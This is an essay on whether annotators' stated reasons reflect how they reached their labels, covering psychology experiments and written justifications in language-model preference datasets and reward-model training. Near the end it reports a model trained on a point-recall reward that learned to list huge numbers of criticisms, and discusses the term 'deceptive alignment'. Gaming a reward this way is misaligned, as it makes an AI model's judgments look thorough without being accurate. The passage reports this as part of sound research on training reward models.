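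Fourteen experienced writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. They also picked one to three supporting excerpts. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always see the story, sometimes with the excerpts and sometimes with both excerpts and arguments. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that had tempted readers in earlier tests, and report accuracy separately according to who had been tempted:

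| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | With excerpts | With excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Excerpts helped on all three sets of questions, but adding arguments did not help further, and accuracy was two to five points lower than with excerpts alone. The excerpts came from the same partisan writers as the arguments, but readers could click on an excerpt to check it in context, much as reviewers in the relevance experiment checked copied passages. Nobody saw the arguments without the excerpts, so arguments alone might still be better than nothing.

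Many readers may have paid the arguments little attention. The median time rose only from 54 to 57 seconds when arguments appeared, although two full-length arguments would total about 170 words. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. This was sensible, because half the arguments supported wrong answers, and writers earned 50 cents each time someone chose a wrong answer they had defended but only ten cents for a right one.

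The amount of support also influenced readers. Each additional excerpt for an answer made them about four percentage points more likely to choose it when arguments were also on screen, and ten more words of argument added about one point. Arguments for right and wrong answers were similar in length, so length didn't indicate which answer was right.

Parrish and colleagues suggest that debate may need several turns, since their writers never responded to each other. Cicero's results are consistent with this, but its workers were also trained in the rules, had no 90-second limit and argued with partners who believed what they were arguing. That one-round arguments failed in Parrish and colleagues' study therefore does not contradict the gains in MicroTalk, where readers had already chosen an answer and saw a single objection to it.

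### A language model as the discussion partner

Live discussion is expensive partly because two people have to be available at once. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the second person with Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. Each of 133 participants labeled one product review as sarcastic or not and judged whether one sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a place. They then discussed both answers with the model, sending at least two messages about each, and could change their labels afterwards. The researchers instructed the model to question participants' reasoning without drawing on outside knowledge, so participants mostly had to defend their own reasons rather than read someone else's.

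The researchers compared the results with published data from *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), in which Schaekermann and colleagues had workers discuss similar items with each other. On the sentences about people and places, participants changed 24% of their answers after talking to the model, compared with 8% in the earlier study. On the 21 sentences with gold labels, final accuracy was 65% with the model and 49% in the earlier study. On sarcasm, participants changed 6% of their labels, compared with 11% in the earlier study, but the difference was not significant.

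The conversations were also quicker. Participants spent about 15 minutes labeling and discussing two items, while people in the earlier study spent up to four hours on ten. But the two groups took part years apart and under different conditions, so the model may not be the reason for the higher accuracy. The 65% is also based on only 71 answers. A better test would randomly assign people to talk to the model, write a justification on their own or just look at their answers again.

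Khadar and colleagues report that the changes annotators made after talking to the model improved accuracy. About 18% of all answers about people and places changed from saying that the sentence expressed the claim to saying that it did not, and only 5% changed the other way. Asking people to point to their evidence may make them doubt a "yes" more readily than a "no". This helps when people have been too quick to say yes, but it would have lowered accuracy on MicroTalk's 20 sentences, where the answer was always "true".

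## Whether stated reasons report how the judgment was made

A written reason can persuade another worker even if it played no part in how its author reached the answer. That may not matter to someone who only wants correct labels. But Kutlu and colleagues used pasted passages to work out why individual workers had made mistakes, which makes sense only if the passages relate to what those workers were thinking. Psychologists have tested how well people can report the causes of their own judgments, mostly with everyday choices that are simpler than annotation.

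### Citing causes that had no effect

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain a judgment usually think of causes that would plausibly produce it, rather than consulting any memory of making it. To them, this feels like looking inward. In a series of small studies, the researchers changed one feature of a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and then asked them whether it had.

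In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. On average, cues like this doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs, but they said they chose Tide because their mother used it or because they liked the box.

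People also blamed things that had made no difference. Of the students who watched a documentary with a power saw running outside, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, though it had no detectable effect.

In the study most like annotation, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent. These three traits were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold teacher found them irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected those ratings and said that these traits had made them dislike him. A rater who scores a chatbot's answer for clarity, accuracy and overall quality could also get cause and effect backwards, justifying a low overall score with faults that seemed serious only because the rater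 already disliked the answer.

There are several objections to these studies. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the factor they varied may have been only one of several causes. For example, a student whose mother uses Tide may have needed both that association and the cue to name the brand. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

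The stockings result has another possible explanation. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have been "shopping around", holding off on choosing the first items they saw. If a shopper moved along the table and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse, they would end up with the last one. They could then truthfully say they chose it because it seemed at least as good as the others.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the 1977 paper was extremely well known but that no experimental research program was continuing its work. Newell and Shanks have since challenged the wider literature on unconscious influences. Their 2023 book argues that much of the evidence fails to replicate, according to Dewey's review, *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*. The 1977 studies are best treated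 as showing that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, but not how often.

### Explicit criteria

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that produced some very accurate reports. Participants read a long application from a woman seeking a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details: whether the application described her as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview or been in a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would influence their own judgments.

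| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be with clients | 0.11 | 0.77 |

People broadly agree about what counts as a sign of intelligence, and their reports of how they judged it were almost perfectly accurate. But observers who had read nothing did just as well (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report does not show that someone has introspected, because they may only be stating a rule everyone knows.

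That conclusion is open to dispute. Each correlation is based on only five details, so chance could change it a lot. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests found clear evidence that participants did know something about what had influenced them. And observers might agree with participants because both understand people well.

An annotator's stated reason deserves more trust when the annotator had an explicit rule to apply. Nisbett and Wilson point out that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who are formally taught how to weigh evidence, can report at least roughly what they relied on. An annotator with detailed guidelines is in a similar position. In MicroTalk, one rule was that working in a city did not count as living there, and a worker who answered "false" and cited that rule was probably right about why. A worker asked which of two paragraphs is more pleasant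 to read has no rule to cite, so the stated reason deserves less trust.

Citing a rule doesn't prove that a worker used it, since the worker could decide by feel and then look up a guideline that fits. Nisbett and Wilson suggest a control that would also work well for annotation. Researchers could show a second worker only the item and the label, and ask them to guess why the first worker chose that label. If these guesses predict the first worker's later labels as well as the first worker's own reasons do, an outsider could have made up equally informative reasons.

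The delay before people give their reasons probably matters too. Nisbett and Wilson expect reports to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was in front of them. Other researchers compared what people said while thinking aloud with what they reported afterwards, and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in the later reports on every task. Annotators usually write their reasons within seconds or minutes, so they should at least remember the item.

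### Defending a choice they had not made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but for three of these he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

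Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting everyone who later said they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Even with unlimited time and quite different faces, participants immediately noticed only 27%. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the face they were handed had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. A few described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so the stated reasons sometimes partly reflected the real ones.

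The researchers then compared explanations for swapped and genuine choices. Three raters, who did not know which explanations were for swapped choices, found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the two kinds were. Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

Explanations of genuine choices may still have been more accurate than explanations of swapped ones. Someone who remembers why they preferred a face will give that reason when handed the photo they chose, and may make up a reason of similar length and tone when handed the other one. Johansson and colleagues mention the idea that people usually invent their reasons, but call it a radical reading. Another objection is that choosing between strangers' faces has no consequences and no criteria. This objection is weaker for a 2012 study in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly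 reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. In that study, 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

A misclick is the closest thing in annotation to a swapped photograph. Suppose a worker means to choose "relevant" but clicks "not relevant", and the form then asks why the page is not relevant. The Sun Tzu quotation that the worker pasted beneath "Definitely Not Relevant" exposed such a mistake. Another worker might accept the label on the screen and defend it well, and a reviewer could not tell that it was chosen by accident.

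### Reasons that change the judgment

Looking for reasons can also change what people decide. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted strawberry jams, and the preferences of those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than the preferences of those who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons, and students who evaluated every attribute of every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

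Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each method. Analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes can make all the options seem moderately good, so people distinguish less between them. The second effect could be a problem for annotation projects that make raters assess a long list of qualities before giving an overall score.

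A judgment that changes when people think about their reasons is not necessarily worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that the new attitude might be better informed, but they argue that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the change also does not show that people were ignorant of their original reasons, because being asked for reasons may lead them to consider things that had not influenced them before.

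In the search-relevance experiment, by contrast, workers who had to copy a passage gave more accurate labels, even when the researchers ignored the passages. A plausible explanation is that the evidence for relevance is on the page and easy to point to, while the taste of jam is hard to put into words. If so, asking for reasons should do the most harm when a good judgment depends on an overall impression, such as whether a joke is funny or a reply sounds condescending. Collecting the label before the reasons may also reduce the harm, because the jam effect requires people to look for reasons before they settle on an answer.

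### Expecting to answer for a judgment

A worker who knows that a reason is due may think differently from the start. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone. They concluded that this makes people think harder and more self-critically mainly under certain conditions, which annotation tasks meet to varying degrees:

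| Condition | Whether annotation usually meets it |
|---|---|
| People learn that they must justify themselves before they form an opinion | Yes, from the second item on, even if the form asks for the label first |
| They do not know what the audience thinks | Partly, since guidelines show the requester's general view but not the answer to this item |
| The audience wants accuracy | Yes |
| The audience cares how they reached the judgment, not only what it was | Often not, since pay and rejection tend to depend on the label |
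| The audience is reasonably well informed | It varies, since the requester may never have read the item |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Yes, since the requester is paying |

The more basic problem is that nobody may read the reasons. Requiring them makes workers accountable only if the workers believe someone will read them. In the 2018 repeat of the relevance experiment, the workers who pasted text from the wrong document had apparently realised that nobody was checking.

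Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability helps when people go wrong through lack of attention, but not when they lack knowledge or training. It can even make some errors worse. For example, people who have to justify a prediction may give more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they want to seem thorough. Most of the workers' mistakes in the 2018 repeat came from overlooking something on the page or misunderstanding the search. Accountability could plausibly reduce the oversights, but a worker who wrongly thinks the searcher wants to read about Wilson's disease will carefully justify the wrong label.

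### What annotators write when the box is compulsory

Omar Alonso, who ran early relevance experiments on Mechanical Turk, reported in 2009 that requiring comments led workers to write unhelpful text. Later projects responded with automatic checks. For e-SNLI (2018), Camburu and colleagues collected explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs from an existing dataset for natural language inference, the task used in VariErr. Workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation.

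A program rejected explanations shorter than three words and explanations that copied one of the sentences, and required workers to reuse at least half the words they had highlighted. The researchers also searched for empty formulas, such as stating that the first sentence implies the second, and had about 11% of the explanations rewritten. When they graded a sample of 1,000 by hand, the error rate was still just under 10%.

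The program also restricted which words workers could highlight as evidence. For a contradiction, they had to highlight something in both sentences. For a neutral pair, they could only highlight words in the second, even if they had based their judgment on something in the first. These rules made the highlights more uniform, but they also mean that the highlights partly reflect the researchers' theory of the task.

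CoS-E (2019), by Rajani and colleagues, did something similar for about 11,000 multiple-choice questions that require common sense, but its checks caught much less. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that one misspelled explanation, about how rivers flow "trough valleys", appeared 529 times in one version. The explanation is grammatical and long enough to pass a simple filter, which can't check whether a sentence is relevant to the question.

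The researchers gave the label to the workers who wrote the explanations in these two datasets, so even the good explanations cannot show how the label was chosen. Like the people holding the wrong photograph, the workers were justifying a choice they had not made, although the workers knew this. Their explanations may still be sound arguments for the label. But a researcher who treats them as a record of how people solve the task assumes that people justify someone else's answer with the same reasoning they would have used to reach it.

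### How the wording changes the highlights

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much highlights depend on the instructions. They took 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 questions from CoS-E, and had three workers mark the important words in each under each of seven versions of the instructions. These workers also received the correct answer. The share of words they marked varied by a factor of about two:

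| Instruction | Film-review sentences | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each word that supports the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Mark each word that is critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% |
| Mark each word whose removal would lower your confidence in it | 21% | 20% |
| Mark the parts that support it, with examples of short markings | 36% | 33% |
| Mark the parts that support it, with examples of long phrases | 45% | 38% |

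Changing "support" to "critical for predicting" reduced how much workers marked in one dataset and increased it in the other. Both wordings are vaguer than asking about removal, which gave workers a definite test. Workers marked the fewest words under that test in both datasets, and on the film reviews it also produced the best agreement between them. Showing examples changed how much workers marked but did not make them agree more.

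The wording of the instructions should not matter this much if highlights only recorded what had influenced workers. But the words workers marked under the removal test tended to be among those they marked under other instructions. They may therefore have had a stable idea of the evidence and reported more or less of it depending on the question, so the variation does not prove that they were inventing evidence.

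Changing one sentence in the instructions can also reverse the ranking when researchers use human highlights to judge methods that estimate which words influenced a model's answer. Chiang and Lee compared several such methods with the highlights. Under the removal test, Integrated Gradient agreed with people better than a simpler method, Gradient, did (0.47 against 0.42). With the long-phrase examples, it agreed less well (0.34 against 0.41).

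Chiang and Lee also found that requiring workers to mark words did not stop careless work. Workers knew they would not be paid for an answer with no words marked, but about 17% of the answers to the common-sense questions were blank among workers recruited with an approval rate above 80%, compared with about 1.7% among those recruited with a rate above 95%. In every group, some workers marked only the first word or picked words apparently at random. The researchers compared the instructions using workers they had selected by hand, so a project that accepts anyone will probably get noisier highlights.

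### What people cite when they can write anything

In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, Newman, Wang and colleagues asked 75 people on Mechanical Turk whether each of 20 photographs showed a particular thing, such as a nightstand, a crossroads or someone eating. Participants explained each answer, with almost no limits on what they could write, and could not continue until a minute had passed. This produced 1,500 explanations averaging 29 words.

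Only 18% of the explanations described how the participant had decided, for example that they looked right and saw a desk, then looked left and saw a lamp. In most of the others, the participant argued that the label fitted. About 26% included a general definition, such as what a nightstand is for, and 26% mentioned things that were not in the photograph. One participant wrote, "This is a dining room. There are no nightstands in dining rooms."

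In 40% of the explanations, the writer described evidence but never connected it to the label. A person can usually infer the connection, for example that a small table between two hotel beds is a nightstand, but a program might not.

The instructions may account for some of this. Newman and colleagues told participants that they were teaching a computer, which encourages people to define the label more than to recall how they chose it, and 77% said they would have explained differently to a person. Still, the study suggests that many annotators do not take "explain your label" as a question about their own thinking. If they are arguing for the label, their explanations can be honest without describing how they reached it.

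### Whether annotators repeat themselves

An annotator who marks different evidence each time they see the same item is unlikely to be recording a fixed cause of their judgment. Researchers seldom check for this. *Consistency is Key*, a review of language-processing research, found that studies rarely report whether annotators give an item the same label twice, let alone the same reason.

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had three annotators mark the evidence in three claims and repeat the task weeks later. Agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.36. The researchers showed each annotator's agreement with their own earlier marks only in a chart, and the February 2025 version of the paper omits the test. The test could not have settled much because it had only nine repeated markings.

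*LiTEx* (2025) ran a larger test with new annotators instead of the original ones. Two people saw 201 items from e-SNLI with their labels and written explanations, and highlighted the words that supported each explanation. Overlap, the number of words both people marked divided by the number either marked, was 0.889 between the two new annotators, but only 0.659 and 0.712 between each of them and the original highlights. People can evidently agree quite closely on which words fit an explanation they are shown. The original workers highlighted before they wrote, and had stricter rules about where they could highlight, which may explain some of the difference.

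High consistency would not prove that reasons are accurate. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, participants and observers gave almost the same account of what makes someone likeable, and the account was wrong. An annotator with a fixed idea of what evidence should look like could mark the same words every time, regardless of what decided the label. Reasons can also vary without being inaccurate, because an honest annotator who sees ten good reasons to call a review positive could mention different ones on different days.

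### Three claims about a reason

Suppose a worker decides that the Rooterville page is not relevant to a search for adoptable dogs and pastes the line about pigs as the reason. Three claims could each be true without the others: that the line caused the label, that it supports the label, and that having to paste it changed the label.

Asking a worker whether the line caused the label is not enough, since people in the laboratory were often confident and wrong about such causes. An experimenter could instead show the page to some workers with the line and to others without it, and compare their labels. A difference would show that the line influences people in general, although any particular worker might have decided on other grounds. Clear written criteria make it more likely that the stated reason was the real one. When researchers supply the labels and workers only explain them, as in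 e-SNLI and CoS-E, the explanations provide no evidence about what caused the labels.

Whether the line supports the label depends only on the page and the search, so another person can check it without knowing what the worker was thinking. The reviewers in the relevance experiment did this. An invented reason can pass this check as well as a sincere one. The work on e-SNLI highlights is also relevant to this claim, because it shows how far people agree about which words fit a given explanation.

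Showing that a requirement to give reasons changed the labels takes a comparison between people who must give reasons and similar people who need not. The relevance experiment suggests that the requirement improved judgments, while the jam study found that it made them worse. Neither result depends on whether the stated reasons were true.

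## Written reasons in language-model preference data

In preference annotation, raters read a prompt and two answers from a language model and pick the better answer. There is usually no gold label to check their choice against. Developers use the choices to train models, and some also ask raters to write down their reasons. Writing reasons could make raters choose more carefully, and the text could show researchers what a rater noticed or give a model more to learn from, though the standard training method uses only the choices.

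### Learning from the choice alone

Developers first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. They then adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. To learn from choices, a reward model commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

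P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks A. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and training changes the model more.

This calculation does not use written explanations. A rater who picks A after spending five minutes showing that B gets a date wrong has the same effect on the model as a rater who glances at both answers and clicks A.

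In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the strength of each rater's preference as well as the choice. Raters marked the preferred answer as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and the researchers multiplied the penalty by that number. In the example, a rater who calls A much better raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.94. This raised the score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, from 91.5 to 92.7. A rival method, which requires a reward gap at least as large as the stated strength, stayed at 91.5. The researchers chose their training settings by RewardBench score, so luck could explain some of the gain. The strength ratings took raters little extra effort, while getting any benefit from the written reasons proved much harder.

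### About four sentences per choice

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset with annotators hired through the labeling company Scale AI. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. They rated both answers on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, then said which was better and by how much, and justified the choice in a text box. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. The justification was a standard part of the task, and the instructions gave little guidance on how to write it. On average, raters wrote 483 characters, or about four sentences.

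In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One answer uses capital letters and suggests that breathing harder adds oxygen to the air. The sample justification names both faults. The label records only that the other answer is "much better", so a model trained on it would need many such pairs to learn whether the capitals or the false biology mattered more.

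The researchers used the scores, not the written reasons, to discard doubtful judgments. For each pair, they kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. For example, four raters might give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favor the first answer. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the researchers would drop the pair. This rule removed 10% of pairs. Another 22% had an average that rounded to zero, and they left these out of training.

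Agreement rose from a kappa of 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. (This version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.) As in VariErr, most of that rise follows automatically from the filtering. The raw figure is a better measure of how well the raters agreed, and it is only moderate even though everyone had to give a reason.

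The written reasons could have helped with the discarded pairs. If two raters slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero and the pair drops out of training. But the lone rater may have spotted a false claim that the others missed, in which case the pair has a clear winner. A reviewer could find this out by reading the three short justifications, much as the referees did with passages from search results.

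About 7.6% of the justifications never say that one answer is better, and some of these say the two are equally good, though the scale did not allow ties. The researchers dropped these justifications from the text data to keep the format uniform. They could also have used them to identify choices raters made only because the form required one.

To see what raters cared about, the researchers used a language model to identify the qualities each justification discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of justifications, correctness in 61.4% and verbosity in 23.6%. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humor, which the researchers take as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance.

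That reading relies too heavily on the raters' accounts. The guidelines put instruction-following and correctness first, so the raters knew what a good justification should mention. A friendly tone could still have swayed them, and so could the order of the answers. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though the researchers point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If order did matter, the raters are unlikely to have mentioned it in their justifications, just as none of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings.

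### A limit of one or two sentences

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has much shorter reasons, limited to one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed software work experience, and those who judged answers in other languages had to be fluent.

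| | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 9,125 | 40,476 |
| Average justification | 483 characters | 215 characters |
| Average conversation before the answers | 711 characters | 2,638 characters |
| Agreement after filtering (kappa) | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Justifications with a word about correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Justifications with a word about length or detail | 46.5% | 31.2% |

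The comparison can't establish that halving the length limit on reasons left agreement unchanged, because the prompts, the models that wrote the answers, the annotators and the guidelines also changed. The two kappas also seem to cover different pairs, since the 0.890 appears to include pairs whose average rounded to zero. The comparable figure for the earlier dataset is 0.843. Raters of the English pairs in the new dataset gave strong preferences more often, which tends to raise this kind of kappa. Most importantly, *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports no agreement figure from before the filtering.

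Raters did not necessarily write less in total, because the guidelines also asked for a feedback comment of 50 to 250 words on each answer. After writing two such comments, a rater had already done most of the thinking and only had to state the result in the short justification.

The shorter reasons seem to contain less. They are less likely to mention correctness, helpfulness, clarity or length, which the researchers attribute to the limit. That may not matter to someone who wants only the main reason for a choice, but it makes omissions hard to interpret, because a rater who doesn't mention a factual error may have overlooked it or run out of room.

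The guidelines also banned first-person statements such as "I think that" and required the first sentence to name the better answer. These rules make the text easier for a program to process, but they also steer annotators towards arguing for their choice rather than describing how they made it. An annotator who wavered between the two answers would struggle to say so in this format.

As before, the researchers filtered the choices by score. They trained their reward models on the scores and did not use the justifications, although other teams have since trained on the dataset's human critiques.

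### Earlier and broader collections

Other projects have collected text alongside preferences, but the text doesn't always explain the rater's choice. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, raters could note what a summary seemed to say before they saw the post. These notes can help identify a misleading summary, but they don't explain why the rater preferred another one. For WebGPT (2021), a system that answered questions by searching the web, raters marked how well the sources supported individual claims and then compared the answers overall. The reward model learned from the overall comparison.

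In PRISM (2024), 1,500 people scored answers from 21 language models and wrote feedback on each conversation as a whole. That feedback can describe what a person wants from a chatbot, but it is hard to tie to any one choice. Community Alignment (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries, and some of the conversations include written explanations. Comparing the choices with and without explanations would be fair only if people had been randomly assigned to explain.

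### The experiment nobody has run

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, write that requiring reasons makes annotators evaluate answers more carefully and produces more reliable labels. They cite earlier work on the HelpSteer datasets, but neither *HelpSteer2-Preference* nor *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a group of raters who chose without giving reasons, so neither can show these effects. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized comparison of preference annotation with and without written reasons. The gains from copied passages in the search-relevance experiment make the claim plausible, but choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task.

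The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs in one of three ways: choice only, choice with one sentence, or choice with about four sentences. Some answers should contain planted errors, so that the better answer is known. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, includes pairs built this way, some by changing a single word. On the remaining pairs, the researchers could compare agreement before any filtering.

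They should then discard the written reasons and train a reward model only on each group's choices. Any difference between the models would come from those choices. The choice-only group should also get enough extra raters so that both groups cost the same.

Some pairs in the test should differ mainly in tone or humor. Raters who have to write a reason may favor the answer with fewer faults they can name, such as capital letters in a list, over one that is more pleasant to read. The jam study suggests that this could make preferences worse, and a test with only factual errors would not detect it.

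### Writing the reason before the verdict

Whatever reasons do to the choices, a model might still learn something from the text. The most direct method is to train a language model to write a justification and then name the better answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the raters' own justifications as the text to imitate. They trained the same model on shorter targets for comparison:

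| What the model learned to write | RewardBench overall | Hard chat questions | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification, then the verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| One sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only the number of the better answer | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Overall, the model did better without any reasons. The full justifications raised its score on hard chat questions, the category most like the training data, by 2.2 points, but lowered its score on math and code by 6 points. The researchers suspect that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by copying human explanations. They caution that the data covered fewer than 7,000 pairs and that raters had written in whatever form they liked. Using up to three raters' justifications per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1.

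The training target may be part of the problem, because a model that learns to imitate a justification is scored on every word of it, and only one of those words indicates which answer won. Zaidan and Eisner had to reduce the influence of their highlights for a similar reason, but the HelpSteer2 experiment reports no such adjustment.

A model can also write its own reason and be rewarded only for the verdict. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 data to train a model that wrote an analysis of two answers and was rewarded more the closer its scores came to the raters' scores. The best version reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best ordinary reward model. But it started from a different language model, one already trained to reason at length. In a separate test on the full dataset, the same method reached 82.7% with the reasoning model and 72.5% with an ordinary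 one. The advantage may therefore come from the starting model, and the human justifications did not contribute to it.

### Rewarding reasons that match a person's

A model rewarded only for its verdict can be right half the time by guessing between two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this weakness with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly prefers the first answer, but it gives better structure as the reason and writes that both answers are factually correct. A human rater prefers the first because the second wrongly blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. Training on the verdict alone would reward the model's judgment despite its mistake about the facts.

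The researchers compared models' critiques with the human critiques in HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the correct verdict, its critique did not match the rater's 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. The researchers call these critiques flawed, which is too strong, because a model can make a good point that the rater left out, especially if the rater had to be brief.

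Human critiques seem to make a model's reasons easier to check. The researchers labeled 49 model critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini agreed with only 24 of those labels when it judged the critiques by itself, but with 42 when it compared each critique's main points with those in the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. The sample is small, but the improvement for GPT-5 mini is large.

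They then built the comparison into training. The model writes several judgments of the same pair, and each receives a reward:

- −1 if the format is invalid
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique matches the human one

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. To decide whether a critique matches, GPT-5 mini lists the main points in both texts and calculates F1, which falls when the model omits the rater's points or adds others. The cutoff is 0.5. If the rater made two points and the model makes three, the model scores 0.4 and misses the bonus when one point is shared, but scores 0.8 and gets the bonus when two are shared. When the researchers counted only how many of the rater's points appeared, the model learned to list huge numbers of criticisms.

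Human critiques existed for only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, a second model predicted whether a critique deserved the bonus. In a smaller trial, applying the bonus only where human critiques existed had worked worse than never using it.

Across seven tests, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper reports 64.8% with the bonus, but that is not the average of the seven scores it lists.) A gain of about two points is modest for a method that needs tens of thousands of human critiques and lengthens each training step by at least 26%. The model's critiques changed more noticeably. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, which suggests that it was finding more specific faults.

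### Turning reasons into checklists

A model cannot learn from a single similarity score which points it missed. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 split each human reason into separate points. In one example, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The raters' reasons became four points: the first answer omits the name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose the second answer, but o3 found three of the four points, while o3-mini found none and praised the second answer's emoji.

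The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points that humans made. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right choice with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims. These results give no evidence of concealment, and a low score can also mean that the model had other good reasons.

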